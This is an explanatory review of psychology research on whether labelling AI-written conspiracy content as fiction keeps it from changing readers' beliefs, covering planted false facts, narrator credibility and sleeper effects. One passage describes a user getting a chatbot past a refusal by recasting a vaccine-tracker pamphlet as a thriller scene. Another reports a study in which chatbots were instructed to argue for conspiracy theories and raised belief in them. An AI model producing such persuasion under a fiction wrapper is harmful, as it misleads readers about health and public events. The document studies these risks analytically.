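# Does fictional framing stop AI-generated conspiracy content from changing beliefs?

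## How fiction, framing and belief change are defined and measured

Fictional framing means presenting a text as invented, through a label, a genre or a story form, regardless of what the text claims about the real world. Psychologists have studied for decades how much stories change people's real beliefs when they know the stories are made up. They call this effect narrative persuasion, which covers any change in real-world beliefs, attitudes or behaviour that a story causes. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write conspiracy stories on request. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that these models can also change people's minds by arguing for a conspiracy theory directly. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned a fictional frame to AI-written conspiracy content,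 so conclusions about its effect rest on separate studies of fiction and of AI persuasion.

An invented example shows three separate questions about fictional framing. In a thriller, a scientist named Dr Hale puts a drop of a real vaccine under a microscope and "proves" to a reporter that it hides a tracking device. Ana reads the scene knowing that it is fiction. Does she find the claim about the vaccine more believable afterwards? A year later, Ben sees Dr Hale's speech in a screenshot with no title or author. Does he know that it came from a novel? Carl asks a chatbot for a pamphlet saying that the vaccine hides a tracker, gets a refusal, and asks for the thriller scene instead. Does the fictional framing get the chatbot to write it?

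These questions can have different answers, though people tend to treat them as one when they call something "only fiction". The frame might protect Ana completely and do nothing for Ben, because whoever made the screenshot cut it off (loss of the frame). Carl's success depends on the model and its maker's rules. He might get the chapter under a creative-writing exception, meaning a rule or practice under which a model writes as fiction what it would decline to assert, but readers still might not believe it. Costello and colleagues measured the model's behaviour and its effect separately in their chatbot study. A second AI model judged whether the chatbot had tried to persuade in the direction it was told to, which gives a compliance rate, and the participants' own ratings showed whether the attempt worked.

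*Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) defines fictional information as information that the person remembering it takes to be "decoupled" from the real world, meaning that nobody intends it to be checked against the facts. But a story can mix invented and real things. Dr Hale is invented, the vaccine is real, and the chapter may well be right about who regulates it. The word "novel" on the cover applies to the whole story, so even Ana has to use what she already knows to work out which parts are true. The paper points out that this gets harder with time, because a reader has the cover and the genre in view while reading but usually has neither when a claim comes to mind later. After a few months, Ana may be in much the same position as Ben.

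### What counts as a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory is a claim, contrary to the publicly accepted account, that a group secretly coordinated to cause an event or hide a truth. Conspiracy fiction is a story whose plot depends on such a scheme, whether or not it names real people and events.

Scholars have never agreed on one definition of "conspiracy theory". Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026), in *How conspiracy theories are defined*, collected 107 definitions and found that most include intention (84%), a coalition of several actors (75%) and secrecy (72%). Only 18% require the claim to contradict an official account. Without that requirement, a definition can include accepted history. *Conspiracy Theories*, a philosophical text, gives the example of the Gunpowder Plot of 1605. On a neutral definition, the ordinary view that Guy Fawkes and others plotted to blow up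 the English Parliament is a conspiracy theory. A reader who came to believe in the plot through a novel about Fawkes would then count as having adopted a conspiracy theory, even though the plot was real.

A claim that contradicts the accepted account can still be true. Costello and colleagues use a definition by the psychologists Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton, which *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* quotes at length. Under this definition, a given conspiracy theory may be true, but conspiracy theories as a group are more likely to be false than other beliefs. Researchers who describe participants as misled therefore need to check separately whether the claims are false. Costello and colleagues did this with an AI fact-checker that had web access, which rated 91% of the theories their participants supplied as false and 2% as true.

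### What a story can change

If the chapter does influence Ana, it could change her belief about a specific fact. She might now think that the vaccine contains a transmitter or, less dramatically, that it spoils above minus seventy degrees, because Dr Hale said so in passing. The chapter could also change an evaluative belief, such as whether vaccines are risky, or her trust in a real group, such as the manufacturer or the health ministry. Or it could change her general tendency to suspect plots, which psychologists call conspiracy mentality and often regard as a fairly stable attitude.

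Studies measure different targets from this list, and a null result on one is weak evidence about the others. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, had people read about a psychiatric patient stabbing a girl in a shopping mall, then asked for evaluations, including whether malls are safe. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, describe an earlier experiment on trust, in which people who had just watched *Camino*, a film critical of the Catholic organisation Opus Dei, thought worse of the organisation than people who had not yet seen it. Their own study used an episode of the television series *The X-Files*. They wrote three statements to match its plot, including one that Western governments will go as far as assassination to protect secrets, and added a twelve-item scale of conspiracy mentality. Measuring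 the two separately makes sense because a viewer could come to believe in one secret weapons programme without growing more suspicious in general.

Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, review experiments in which readers were more likely to accept claims that would hold anywhere than details tied to the story's own world. Viewers of a political drama may pick up opinions about political issues, but they are unlikely to think that its president holds office. Similarly, Ana is unlikely to think Dr Hale is real, but she could finish the book believing that vaccines can carry electronics.

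### Points, percentages and effect sizes

The simplest way to measure belief change is to have people rate their belief before and after. Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rate their belief in it from 0 to 100, talk to the chatbot, and rate it again. Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the conversation. People may guess what the experimenter wants, or just answer a little differently the second time. The team did not include a no-persuasion group because earlier studies with the same set-up had found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. They randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, so the difference between those two groups doesn't depend on how much ratings would have changed anyway.

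A control group deals more directly with the problem of participants trying to keep their answers consistent. In the first *X-Files* study, the last digit of participants' phone numbers determined whether they answered the belief questions before or after watching the episode. Each person answered only once, so they had no earlier answers to match. But people's beliefs differ a lot to begin with, and with groups of 37 and 41, those differences can easily hide a modest effect.

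To measure belief in planted facts, researchers often put a false statement in a story and later give readers a general-knowledge test. Gander and colleagues mention readers who knew that a story was fictional and still came to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Researchers compare the share of wrong answers with the share among people who never read the error. An increase of ten percentage points means that about one reader in ten gave the planted answer because of the story. This is a different quantity from a ten-point change on a belief scale, which could mean that everybody became slightly less sure of something.

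To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert raw points into a standardised effect size, written *d* or *g*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Here is a calculation with invented figures. A hundred people read Dr Hale's chapter and another hundred read a chapter about sailing. All of them then rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the vaccine hides a tracking device. The sailing group averages 12 and the thriller group 18, and the standard deviation is 20 in both:

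*d* = (18 − 12) / 20 = 0.3

Hedges' *g* is the same figure with a correction for small samples. With 200 readers, the correction multiplies it by 1 − 3/(4 × 198 − 1), giving 0.299. A common rule of thumb calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the readers had agreed with one another more closely, with a standard deviation of 10, the same six-point shift would give an effect size of 0.6, twice as large.

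Two studies of conspiracy beliefs report the same standardized effect size, although the change in points was about half as large again in the second. When Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to argue for a conspiracy theory using only accurate claims, belief rose by 4.55 points (*g* = 0.38). *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Belief ended up 6.95 points lower than among people who had chatted about something irrelevant (*d* = 0.38). Costello's participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so their starting ratings probably clustered near the middle of the scale, and a narrow spread inflates *g*. Where both studies use a 0–100 scale, the changes in points are safer to compare.

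An average doesn't show how belief change is distributed across readers. A mean rise of six points could come from every reader moving by six, or from one in ten moving by sixty while the rest didn't change. The difference matters to anyone worried about the few people who might act on a false belief. Small studies also tend to miss small effects. Nera and colleagues calculated that their first study had only a 60% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.50.

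### Two predictions about a false claim

One theory is that readers store what they learn from fiction apart from what they know about the world, so they don't come to believe what a fictional character says. Green and Brock mention early evidence for this from the 1980s. If the theory is right, a fiction label should keep readers from believing a claim for as long as they remember where it came from.

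The psychologist Daniel Gilbert instead argued, following the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, that people accept a statement as they understand it, and that rejecting it is a later step that takes effort. Descartes, by contrast, thought that people can understand a statement first and decide later whether to believe it. If Gilbert is right, Ana briefly believes each of Dr Hale's sentences, and the label helps only if she has the attention and the inclination to go back and reject them.

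Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, showed people true and false statements and sometimes interrupted them while they were taking a statement in. The interruption made people more likely to mistake a false statement for a true one. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) had people read a crime report in which some statements were labeled false, then recommend a prison term for the defendant. Some had to search for the digit 5 in a string of numbers while they read. According to the summary on Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, these distracted readers recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice that when they made it look worse. Undistracted readers recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively.

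Those labels meant "false", whereas "fiction" is a weaker warning because it doesn't indicate whether any particular sentence is true. On Gilbert's account, the reader of a novel therefore has even less to prompt a correction. That step from false statements to fiction is an inference, however, and the experiments behind the account are also disputed. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, object that participants in such experiments could answer only "true" or "false". Undecided participants had to guess, and the data can't distinguish a guess of "true" from a belief.

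Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated one of Gilbert's experiments with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically accept every statement. It also suggests that many readers would effortlessly reject the claim about the tracking device but accept the one about the storage temperature.

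The Spinozan view still has defenders. *Belief*, a paper in the philosophy of mind, notes that people use what they accept while distracted as a premise in later reasoning, which they would not obviously do with a mere guess. Popular versions claim much more. In Nautilus' *Most of the Mind Can't Tell Fact from Fiction* (2019), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies argues that most of the mind does not realise that fiction is fiction, but his evidence is mostly about perception and emotion, such as optical illusions and reactions to pictures of faces. Immediate reactions, such as flinching at a film monster, are poor evidence that a viewer still believes the fiction the next day.

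Readers may partly merge fictional information with their knowledge of the real world and partly keep it separate. *The Representation of Fictional Information* (Gerrig and Prentice, 1991) reached this conclusion after finding that fictional facts influenced readers' judgments about the real world in one experiment and stayed partly separate in another.

### Transportation and counterarguing

Transportation is a reader's absorption in a story, with attention, feeling and mental imagery focused on its events. Green and Brock measure it with a questionnaire in which readers rate fifteen statements from 1 to 7, giving totals from 15 to 105. One statement is that the reader was mentally involved in the narrative. Another, that the reader's mind wandered, is scored in reverse.

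Counterarguing means mentally raising objections to a message while taking it in. Green and Brock give several reasons why absorption in a story should reduce it. Absorbed readers have less access to facts that contradict the story, and stopping to check Dr Hale's chemistry would spoil their enjoyment. A thriller is also presented as entertainment, so little in it prompts them to check. These reasons add to Gilbert's account an explanation of why the correction never happens. Absorption might also persuade by making events feel like the reader's own experience, or by creating an attachment to a character whose views then carry more weight.

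A questionnaire given after reading cannot show whether absorption changed people's beliefs, because somebody who already distrusts vaccines may enjoy the chapter more. Green and Brock therefore tried to change absorption directly by telling some readers to look for language too hard for a fourth-grader. This reduced both absorption and agreement with the beliefs the story implied, although people looking for hard words may also have taken in less of the story. Instructions meant to deepen absorption did not succeed. Green and Appel cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Ratcliff and Sun, in which stories provoked less resistance, such as counterarguing and anger, than non-narrative messages did, even when the intent to persuade was obvious.

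Dr Hale fits this theory poorly because the character's claims come in a lecture to the reporter. Many stories persuade through their events, but Green and Appel caution that transportation may not be the main mechanism when a story relies on explicit claims, such as those in dialogue. Readers may then weigh the claims more as they would an ordinary argument. Ana could be gripped by the car chase that follows the lecture and still think the lecture was silly.

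## False facts planted in short stories

In the thriller, Dr Hale mentions in passing that the vaccine spoils above minus seventy degrees. Nobody argues for the claim, and Ana has little reason to stop and think about it. Psychologists have run many experiments on remarks like this because it is easy to put them in a story and then quiz readers on them.

### The basic experiment

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that mentioned facts about the real world, then take a general-knowledge test after a short delay. Each fact had a correct, a misleading and a neutral version. In the correct version, a character might say that he hoped to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. The misleading version replaced the Pacific with the Atlantic, and the neutral version didn't name the ocean. The neutral version gives the baseline, since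 some people already think the Atlantic is the largest.

The team ran three experiments. People answered the questions using what they had read, right or wrong, for both well-known and obscure facts. Reading the stories repeatedly made the effect larger, even though it gave people more chances to spot the mistakes.

Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2022), in *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, later put 24 of the same facts into two stories and gave them to 72 undergraduates. They told the students not to guess and to leave a question blank if they didn't know the answer. The students' answers divided up like this:

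| Version in the story | False answer (such as the Atlantic) | Right answer | Blank or another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| Neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% | 64.8% |
| Misleading | 36.5% | 21.2% | 42.3% |

One misleading phrase raised the share of false answers by about 32 percentage points, from 4.6% to 36.5%. The share of right answers fell by only about nine points, so most of the extra false answers came from people who would otherwise have left a blank or made a different mistake. But blanks and other mistakes were also more common than right answers to begin with. The misleading version replaced a little under a third of the right answers and a little over a third of the blanks and other mistakes, so knowing the answer seems to have given readers very little protection.

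### Readers who already knew the answer

Those percentages compare groups of answers, so they can't show whether a particular reader gave up a correct one. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, checked this by quizzing people two weeks before they read the stories. On the later test, people repeated errors from the stories, such as that Franklin invented the light bulb, even on questions they had previously got right, including those they had answered with the highest confidence. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't. The experimenters had warned these readers that the stories might contain false information, according to an article about reading in The Conversation.

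The psychologist Lisa Fazio, who led that study, describes the underlying problem in another article for The Conversation as knowledge neglect, in which people have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. In the standard demonstration, experimenters ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. In the original study, 80% of participants missed the mistake, although they knew that the ark was Noah's and had been warned that some questions would contain errors. People do notice the mistake when the question names Nixon instead. One explanation is that people accept a statement if it is close enough to what they know, which works well in ordinary conversation because speakers often make small slips.

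Expertise helps a bit. Biology graduate students are less likely than history students to accept a question that describes water as containing helium, but some of them still try to answer it.

Refreshing people's knowledge just before they read has mixed results. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* compared people who studied the right answers a few minutes before reading with people who studied them a week earlier. Recent study protected readers, but in further experiments, retrieving the answers from memory did not. This is a little odd, because if the only problem were that the right answer is slow to come to mind, having just recalled it should help too.

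### Warnings and closer reading

If readers have the knowledge but don't use it, warning them to be careful might help. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried this in three experiments. In the first, they warned students that the stories contained errors, but this did not reduce the students' reliance on the stories. Perhaps the students took the warning seriously but were too busy following the plot to act on it. So in the second experiment, the researchers warned everybody and used some stories at a sixth-grade reading level and others at a twelfth-grade level. The easier stories should have left readers with more attention for checking, but readers picked up no fewer errors from them.

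In the third experiment, readers pressed a key each time they noticed an error. They then repeated fewer errors on the test, but still repeated about 5% of those they had noticed, according to Dreyer's (2013) blog summary of the paper. Houghton and colleagues found a similar share of false answers after stories without errors, so noticing an error may almost cancel its effect. The comparison is rough, because people mostly notice errors about things they know well.

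The bigger problem is that readers notice few of the errors. Fazio describes a similar task in which participants judged every sentence as they read. They caught about 30% of the errors, when their prior knowledge should have let them catch at least 70%.

Two other remedies backfired. Fazio and colleagues played the stories as slow recordings to give people more time to think, and listeners repeated more of the errors. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, printed the critical information in red and told readers to pay special attention to it, which also increased later repetition of the errors. Readers apparently used the extra attention to remember the sentence, and little of it to check whether the sentence was true.

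Having readers fact-check the story themselves works better. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, gave students a 19-page story whose characters discussed general claims, such as whether seat belts save lives. Students made about twice as many mistaken true-or-false judgments after reading the inaccurate versions as after the accurate ones. Those mistakes fell substantially when readers were asked to correct inaccuracies as they read, though few people read novels this way for pleasure.

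These results suggest that a general notice saying "this is fiction" may do little. The warning in the first Marsh and Fazio experiment was more specific, since it told students that the stories contained errors, and it still had no measurable effect. The stories were also plainly fictional, and readers picked up the errors anyway, so a notice would mostly have repeated what they already knew. This is an inference, because the experiments didn't compare the same story with and without a fiction label. They show that readers still learn a good deal of false information from plainly fictional stories, but not how much more they would have learned from a text they took for fact.

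By the time somebody asks Ana how to store the vaccine, she can no longer see the notice, and remembering it may not be enough. Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are not True*, point out that people who remember where they learned something often don't use that memory unless prompted. In one experiment they describe, students suggested ways to improve their university and came back a week later. Students who only had to think of new ideas often repeated somebody else's, while those who had to say where each idea came from rarely plagiarized. A general-knowledge question is more like the first task because it doesn't ask for a source.

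The readers in the 2003 experiments knew they had used the stories, but reading a story also made them more likely to believe they had known the answer before the experiment. This happened even with false answers that people rarely gave without having read the story. Such a reader could remember that a novel mentioned the storage temperature and still think the novel had reminded them of something true.

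A story's setting may protect readers from false facts more than a notice does. Houghton and colleagues describe experiments from 2014 in which readers used less misinformation from stories with unrealistic settings, such as those in fantasy and science fiction. One explanation is that readers can more easily keep facts from an invented world separate from everything else they remember. Readers of Dr Hale's thriller would get little of this protection, because it is set in a recognisable world with real vaccines.

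### Conclusions that the story leaves to the reader

In the studies so far, the stories stated the false fact directly. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, tested whether readers also learn things that a story only implies. They wrote stories in which readers could combine two references to the real world, one later than the other, to deduce something that neither stated alone. The references could be correct, neutral or misleading. The general-knowledge test then covered these deductions.

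Readers made and remembered the deductions, whether or not they fitted the facts. It didn't matter whether the two references were next to each other or many sentences apart.

Suppose a lab technician says early in the thriller that the vaccine contains a certain metal, and forty pages later Dr Hale says that this metal can pick up a radio signal. No character says that the vaccine can pick up a radio signal, but Ana can infer it. A fact-checker reading sentence by sentence would not find this conclusion in the text, and neither would a filter that looks for a forbidden claim. The experiment tested ordinary world knowledge, though, and Ana might well reject such an unusual conclusion even if she accepted both remarks.

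### Who tells the story

Readers take some notice of who is speaking. Houghton and colleagues wrote two versions of each story, one with a reliable narrator and one with an unreliable one. For instance, a medical student either studied hard and remembers every detail or barely paid attention in school. On average, readers rated their trust in reliable narrators at 4.83 out of 7 and in unreliable ones at 3.61.

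Readers gave the planted false answer 40.6% of the time after a reliable narrator and 32.3% after an unreliable one. Subtracting the baselines from the neutral versions, 4.2% and 4.9% respectively, leaves effects of about 36 and 27 points. Making the narrator openly unreliable therefore removed about a quarter of the effect. Nearly all of the difference came from the story about medical school. The narrator's reliability hardly mattered in the other story, about a sea voyage, which portrayed its unreliable narrator more as an oddball than as somebody who didn't know the subject.

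The second experiment therefore focused on expertise. Fifty-two students read a new story whose narrator, Wanda, had either an excellent memory and a good grasp of the subject or a poor memory and little interest in it. A full-page introduction emphasized these traits, and Wanda kept mentioning them. Readers now gave the false answer 53.4% of the time when Wanda was credible and 39.4% when she was not. They gave the right answer despite the misleading sentence 13.2% of the time when she was credible and 25.1% when she was not.

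In the third experiment, 105 students read the story one line at a time and then judged statements as true or false as quickly as they could. They accepted 70.9% of the false statements that a credible Wanda had made, 57.6% of those that an absent-minded Wanda had made, and about 42% of false statements unrelated to the story. This suggests that even the absent-minded Wanda misled some readers, although the baseline is weaker than a neutral version of the story would have been because it uses different statements.

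Thriller writers can make a claim sound right by giving it to a trained expert like Dr Hale, and that choice could matter more than anything on the cover. But Dr Hale is not the narrator, and Houghton and colleagues cite earlier work in which a minor character's credibility had no effect on readers' inferences in three out of four experiments. Houts (2021), in *Facts from Fiction*, tried a subtler approach, making narrators unreliable by having them get two facts wildly wrong before the one that counted, such as putting the Pilgrims on the *Titanic*. Readers then learned clearly less from the last fact when it was true, but the earlier errors didn't give them comparable protection when it was false.

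The cause of the credibility effect is also unclear. Readers may never store a claim from somebody they distrust, or they may store it and reject it at the test because they remember who said it. In the second case, the protection should fade as they forget that the claim came from Wanda. Everybody in these experiments took the test soon after reading, so the data fit either explanation.

### Stories compared with lists

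In both experiments in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (Fazio, Dolan and Marsh, 2015), readers picked up more false facts from a plain list of sentences than from a coherent story, even though they rated the story as more engaging. The list and the story contained the same kind of misleading references and were matched on a number of other features. If absorption in a story kept people from checking what they read, they should have picked up more false facts from the story.

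If transportation caused the learning, readers should have learned more false facts from the more engaging text, but they learned fewer. The researchers favour an explanation based on what readers pay attention to. A story encourages readers to connect events and characters into one picture, so they often overlook small details, including false ones. The sentences in a list don't form such a picture, so readers pay attention to each one.

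In *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, some people also had to fill in missing letters as they read, a task that forces attention onto individual words. This increased the number of errors they picked up from the story but made no difference with the list, where readers were presumably already attending to single sentences. The paper concludes that how people process a text matters more here than how engaging they find it.

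In Green and Brock's experiment, looking for hard words in a story lowered both absorption and agreement with the beliefs the story implied. The letter task also drew attention from the plot to the words, but it increased the learning of false facts. The simplest explanation is that fiction changes beliefs in at least two ways. Absorption may help a story shift a reader's view of whether malls are safe, while readers pick up facts mentioned in passing through ordinary memory, as they would from any text they don't check.

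For Carl, who wanted a pamphlet and settled for a thriller, this means that a story has no special advantage for planting details, and a bare list of false claims might work better. But the result applies to minor details in a story, and Fazio, Dolan and Marsh didn't test claims that are central to the plot. The thriller's whole plot is about the claim that the vaccine hides a tracker, so readers who follow it can hardly overlook the claim. Connecting events into one picture would then help them remember it, and the list might lose its advantage.

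### From trivia to conspiracy theories

The planted facts were plausible mistakes, which is a large part of why readers repeated them. Houts compared small errors, such as naming Saturn as the largest planet, with large ones, such as naming Pluto, and found that readers repeated the small ones more. Houghton and colleagues likewise expect a narrator's credibility to matter less, or not at all, when the facts are less plausible. For most readers, the claim that a vaccine contains a tracking device is more like a large error than a small one. It may seem more plausible to someone who already half believes it, but these studies tell us little about such readers because the researchers mostly treated plausibility as a property of the fact, not of the person.

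People also have no personal or political stake in which ocean is the largest. A claim about a government plot involves whom the reader trusts, so some readers would examine it more closely than a trivia fact, and others would welcome it. The experiments with seat belts and similar claims go somewhat beyond trivia, but nearly all students rejected those claims beforehand and had no particular reason to defend them.

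Most of the tests came within minutes of reading. In the narrator experiments with written tests, readers answered the questions after only a five-minute sorting task. Marsh and colleagues tested people again after a week, and the effects were strongest for facts that had also come up in the first test. Answering "the Atlantic" once may have helped fix it in memory, so their result is weaker evidence about readers who never take a quiz. Some studies of claims that characters argue for found that the effects grew over two weeks. The participants were mostly students, although Marsh, Balota and Roediger, in *Learning facts from fiction*, found that healthy older adults also picked up false facts from stories.

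The hardest objection to answer is that people can repeat something without believing it. Someone asked to name the largest ocean just after reading about the Atlantic may write down the first thing that comes to mind, or may assume the experimenter wants answers from the story. Rapp and colleagues mention the second possibility themselves. Several details count against repetition without belief as a full explanation. Houghton and colleagues asked people not to guess. Rapp and colleagues asked whether statements were true in everyday life, and still found the effect. In the 2003 study, some readers felt they had known the false fact all along, so they were not treating it as something from a story.

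But even a judgment of "true" can be shallow. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* reports experiments that used plain statements instead of stories. Repetition made falsehoods seem truer, even to people who knew better, because participants sometimes relied on how easily a statement came to mind and ignored what they knew. A belief like that might disappear if someone asked "are you sure?", or it might be enough for a reader to share a post without thinking. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a general-knowledge test, because participants never have to defend their answers, bet on them or act on them.

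## Claims argued by fictional characters

Readers of the planted trivia mostly had no settled view to give up. But most readers already think Dr Hale's main claim, that the vaccine hides a tracker, is wrong, and Dr Hale is trying to change somebody's mind. Another group of experiments comes closer to this case, using stories in which characters make general claims that almost everybody rejects, such as that brushing is bad for your teeth.

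Much of this research uses versions of one short story, *The Kidnapping*. Appel and Richter (2007) summarise the plot in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*. A radical political group takes a student named Brad prisoner, but the ending reveals that his parents and friends staged the kidnapping with an actor. During the story, the characters discuss everyday topics, mostly related to health, and half of what they say is false. Although the plot involves a secret scheme, the claims that the researchers test are unrelated to it.

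### Slower answers and mixed memories

In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, Gerrig and Prentice had people read a story, *The Kidnapping*, then timed them as they judged whether statements were true in the real world. People took longer over a statement when a character had asserted the false version, for example that most forms of mental illness are contagious. If readers had kept the story entirely separate from their real-world knowledge, the characters' claims should not have slowed them down. Gerrig and Prentice interpreted the delay as a sign of incorporation, meaning that the fictional claim had become part of what people consult when they judge the real world.

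Such information also stayed partly separate in their second experiment, so they called the result a hybrid representation. For Ana, this might mean that Dr Hale's claim is linked both to what she knows about vaccines and to her memory of the thriller. When somebody mentions vaccines, she could recall the claim with or without remembering the book.

A slow answer is weak evidence of a changed belief, though. A reader who takes longer to reject the claim that mental illness is contagious has still rejected it. The delay might only mean that the reader remembered the conversation in the story and had to set it aside, which is roughly what a fiction label should encourage. Later experiments measured belief more directly by asking people how strongly they agreed with each claim.

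### Stories set on the reader's own campus

In 1997, Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis had students read stories containing weak, unsupported assertions. The stories were set either at the students' own university or at another one. Students became more accepting of the assertions, even blatantly false ones, only when the story was set at the other university. This is plausibly because a familiar setting feels more relevant, so readers examine what the characters say more carefully. If so, Ana should be more skeptical when Dr Hale's laboratory is in her own town.

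*Fictional narratives change beliefs* (Wheeler, Green and Brock, 1999) reports three exact replications. Students again became more willing to accept what the characters said, but the university's location made no reliable difference. The team also measured how closely readers scrutinised the stories and their need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). According to Appel and Richter, the stories persuaded people both high and low in need for cognition.

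A later experiment by Melanie Green makes it look even less likely that familiarity protects readers from persuasion. In the experiment, described in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief* (Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti, 2017), participants read about a gay man who returns to his college fraternity for a reunion and meets homophobia among its current members. Readers already familiar with the story's themes were more absorbed in it, and more absorbed readers agreed more with the beliefs it implied, even after Green controlled for familiarity. These correlations don't show that familiarity makes people easier to persuade, since somebody with gay friends may have agreed with the story's message before reading it. But they give no sign that familiarity protects people.

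Little evidence still supports the idea that familiarity protects readers from false claims in fiction, at least if familiarity means knowing the place or having some personal experience of the subject. The trivia experiments suggested that expertise helps a bit, though. A nurse who handles the vaccine every day may well see what is wrong with Dr Hale's demonstration.

### Beliefs measured at once and after two weeks

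All these experiments measured beliefs soon after reading, but Appel and Richter wanted to know what happens to those beliefs later. They translated *The Kidnapping* into German and moved it to Heidelberg. In a pilot study, all 23 students recognised the story as fiction but thought it was not very typical of literature, so the researchers added a love story.

The final text was 19 pages long and contained 16 claims. It had two versions, each with eight true claims and eight false ones. Each claim was true in one version and false in the other. Of the 81 participants, 29 read each version, and the other 23 read an equally long extract from a crime novel that mentioned none of the topics.

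Participants rated their agreement with statements about the 16 topics on a nine-point scale, and then how certain they were of each rating. Half did this straight after reading and half about two weeks later. Everybody came back for the second session. The researchers scored the ratings so that a higher number meant more agreement with the truth, then subtracted the control group's average. This left the following differences:

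| Rating and version of the claim | Straight after reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth, after a false claim | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| Agreement with the truth, after a true claim | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Certainty, after a false claim | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Certainty, after a true claim | +0.38 | +0.12 |

Readers who had read a false claim agreed less with the truth than the control group did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference would be about four points, or about eight in the group that answered two weeks later. An average change of that size doesn't mean that readers came to think seat belts were useless. True claims had no reliable effect on agreement, perhaps because most people already agreed that exercise is good for the heart.

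The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The significance test looked at the gap between true and false claims, which rose from 0.34 to 0.76 points. About a third of that rise came from the true claims, with which readers agreed slightly more after two weeks. For false claims alone, agreement with the truth was a further 0.27 points lower in the delayed group. Each of the two averages has a standard error of about 0.13, so the standard error of the difference between them is roughly:

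√(0.13² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.18

The extra 0.27 points is about 1.5 times that. If the effect of the false claims had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven.

It is much clearer that the false claims still had an effect after two weeks. But the tests treated the control group's average as exact, although it came from only 23 people. Accounting for the uncertainty in that average would probably still show an effect at two weeks but leave some doubt about the immediate one.

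It is also easy to read too much into the certainty ratings. Straight after reading, people were less certain of their answers when the story had contradicted the truth than when it had confirmed it. Two weeks later, the difference had mostly gone. Appel and Richter concluded that readers had by then absorbed the false claims into their real knowledge, and the review *Stories in Action* likewise reports that people held the changed beliefs with more certainty after two weeks. But the change in the pattern over time was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.32). And the scale measured how sure people were of their own rating, whether they accepted or rejected the false claim, so a reader who was certain that seat belts save lives would also have scored high.

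### Why a belief might grow

When persuasion increases with time after a message, psychologists call it a sleeper effect, a term that goes back to work by Carl Hovland and colleagues in 1949. The effect is absolute if belief in the message rises, and relative if belief falls but more slowly than in a comparison group. Appel and Richter predicted an absolute sleeper effect.

The usual explanation for a delayed rise in belief depends on a discounting cue, which is anything that gives people a reason to distrust a message, such as an unreliable source. Suppose Dr Hale's lecture would raise Ana's belief in the tracker by ten points if she took it at face value, but knowing it comes from a thriller takes away eight of them. She finishes the book two points up. A few months later, the lecture's effect has faded by half, but she has forgotten where she heard it, so she no longer discounts the remaining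 five points. Her belief is now five points up, though she has read nothing new. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the cue has to fade faster than the claim. If Ana forgot both at the same rate, her belief would gradually return to where it started.

Appel and Richter argue that fiction meets this condition. Readers can usually say which facts came from a story just after reading it, but they are worse at this a week later, while vivid events tend to stay in memory. Transportation, or absorption in the story, would contribute to both effects, because absorbed readers form detailed memories of the events and pay little attention to the source of the information.

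The effect of cues in the text can also fade. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes two studies in which people at first rated headlines with sensational openings as less true than plain ones. Belief in the sensational headlines had risen after 54 days in one study and after two weeks in the other.

This explanation doesn't fit fiction well in some ways. In the standard case, which *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies to warnings on fake news, people take in a persuasive message first and then learn of a reason to doubt it. People reading a novel have that reason from the start. The transportation account also holds that absorbed readers hardly discount what they read, so they would have little to forget later. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they can't be sure their readers treated the fictional source as a reason for doubt.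 They suggest testing the explanation by reminding people of the source just before they rate their beliefs. If forgetting the source causes the growth, the reminder should remove it.

*How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) describes a sleeper effect for the source, in which weak arguments from a credible speaker become more persuasive over time. If this also happens with fictional experts, Ana might forget how weak Dr Hale's microscope demonstration was and remember only that a scientist had looked into the claim. Putting "a novel" on the cover would do little to prevent this unless she also remembered that the scientist was invented.

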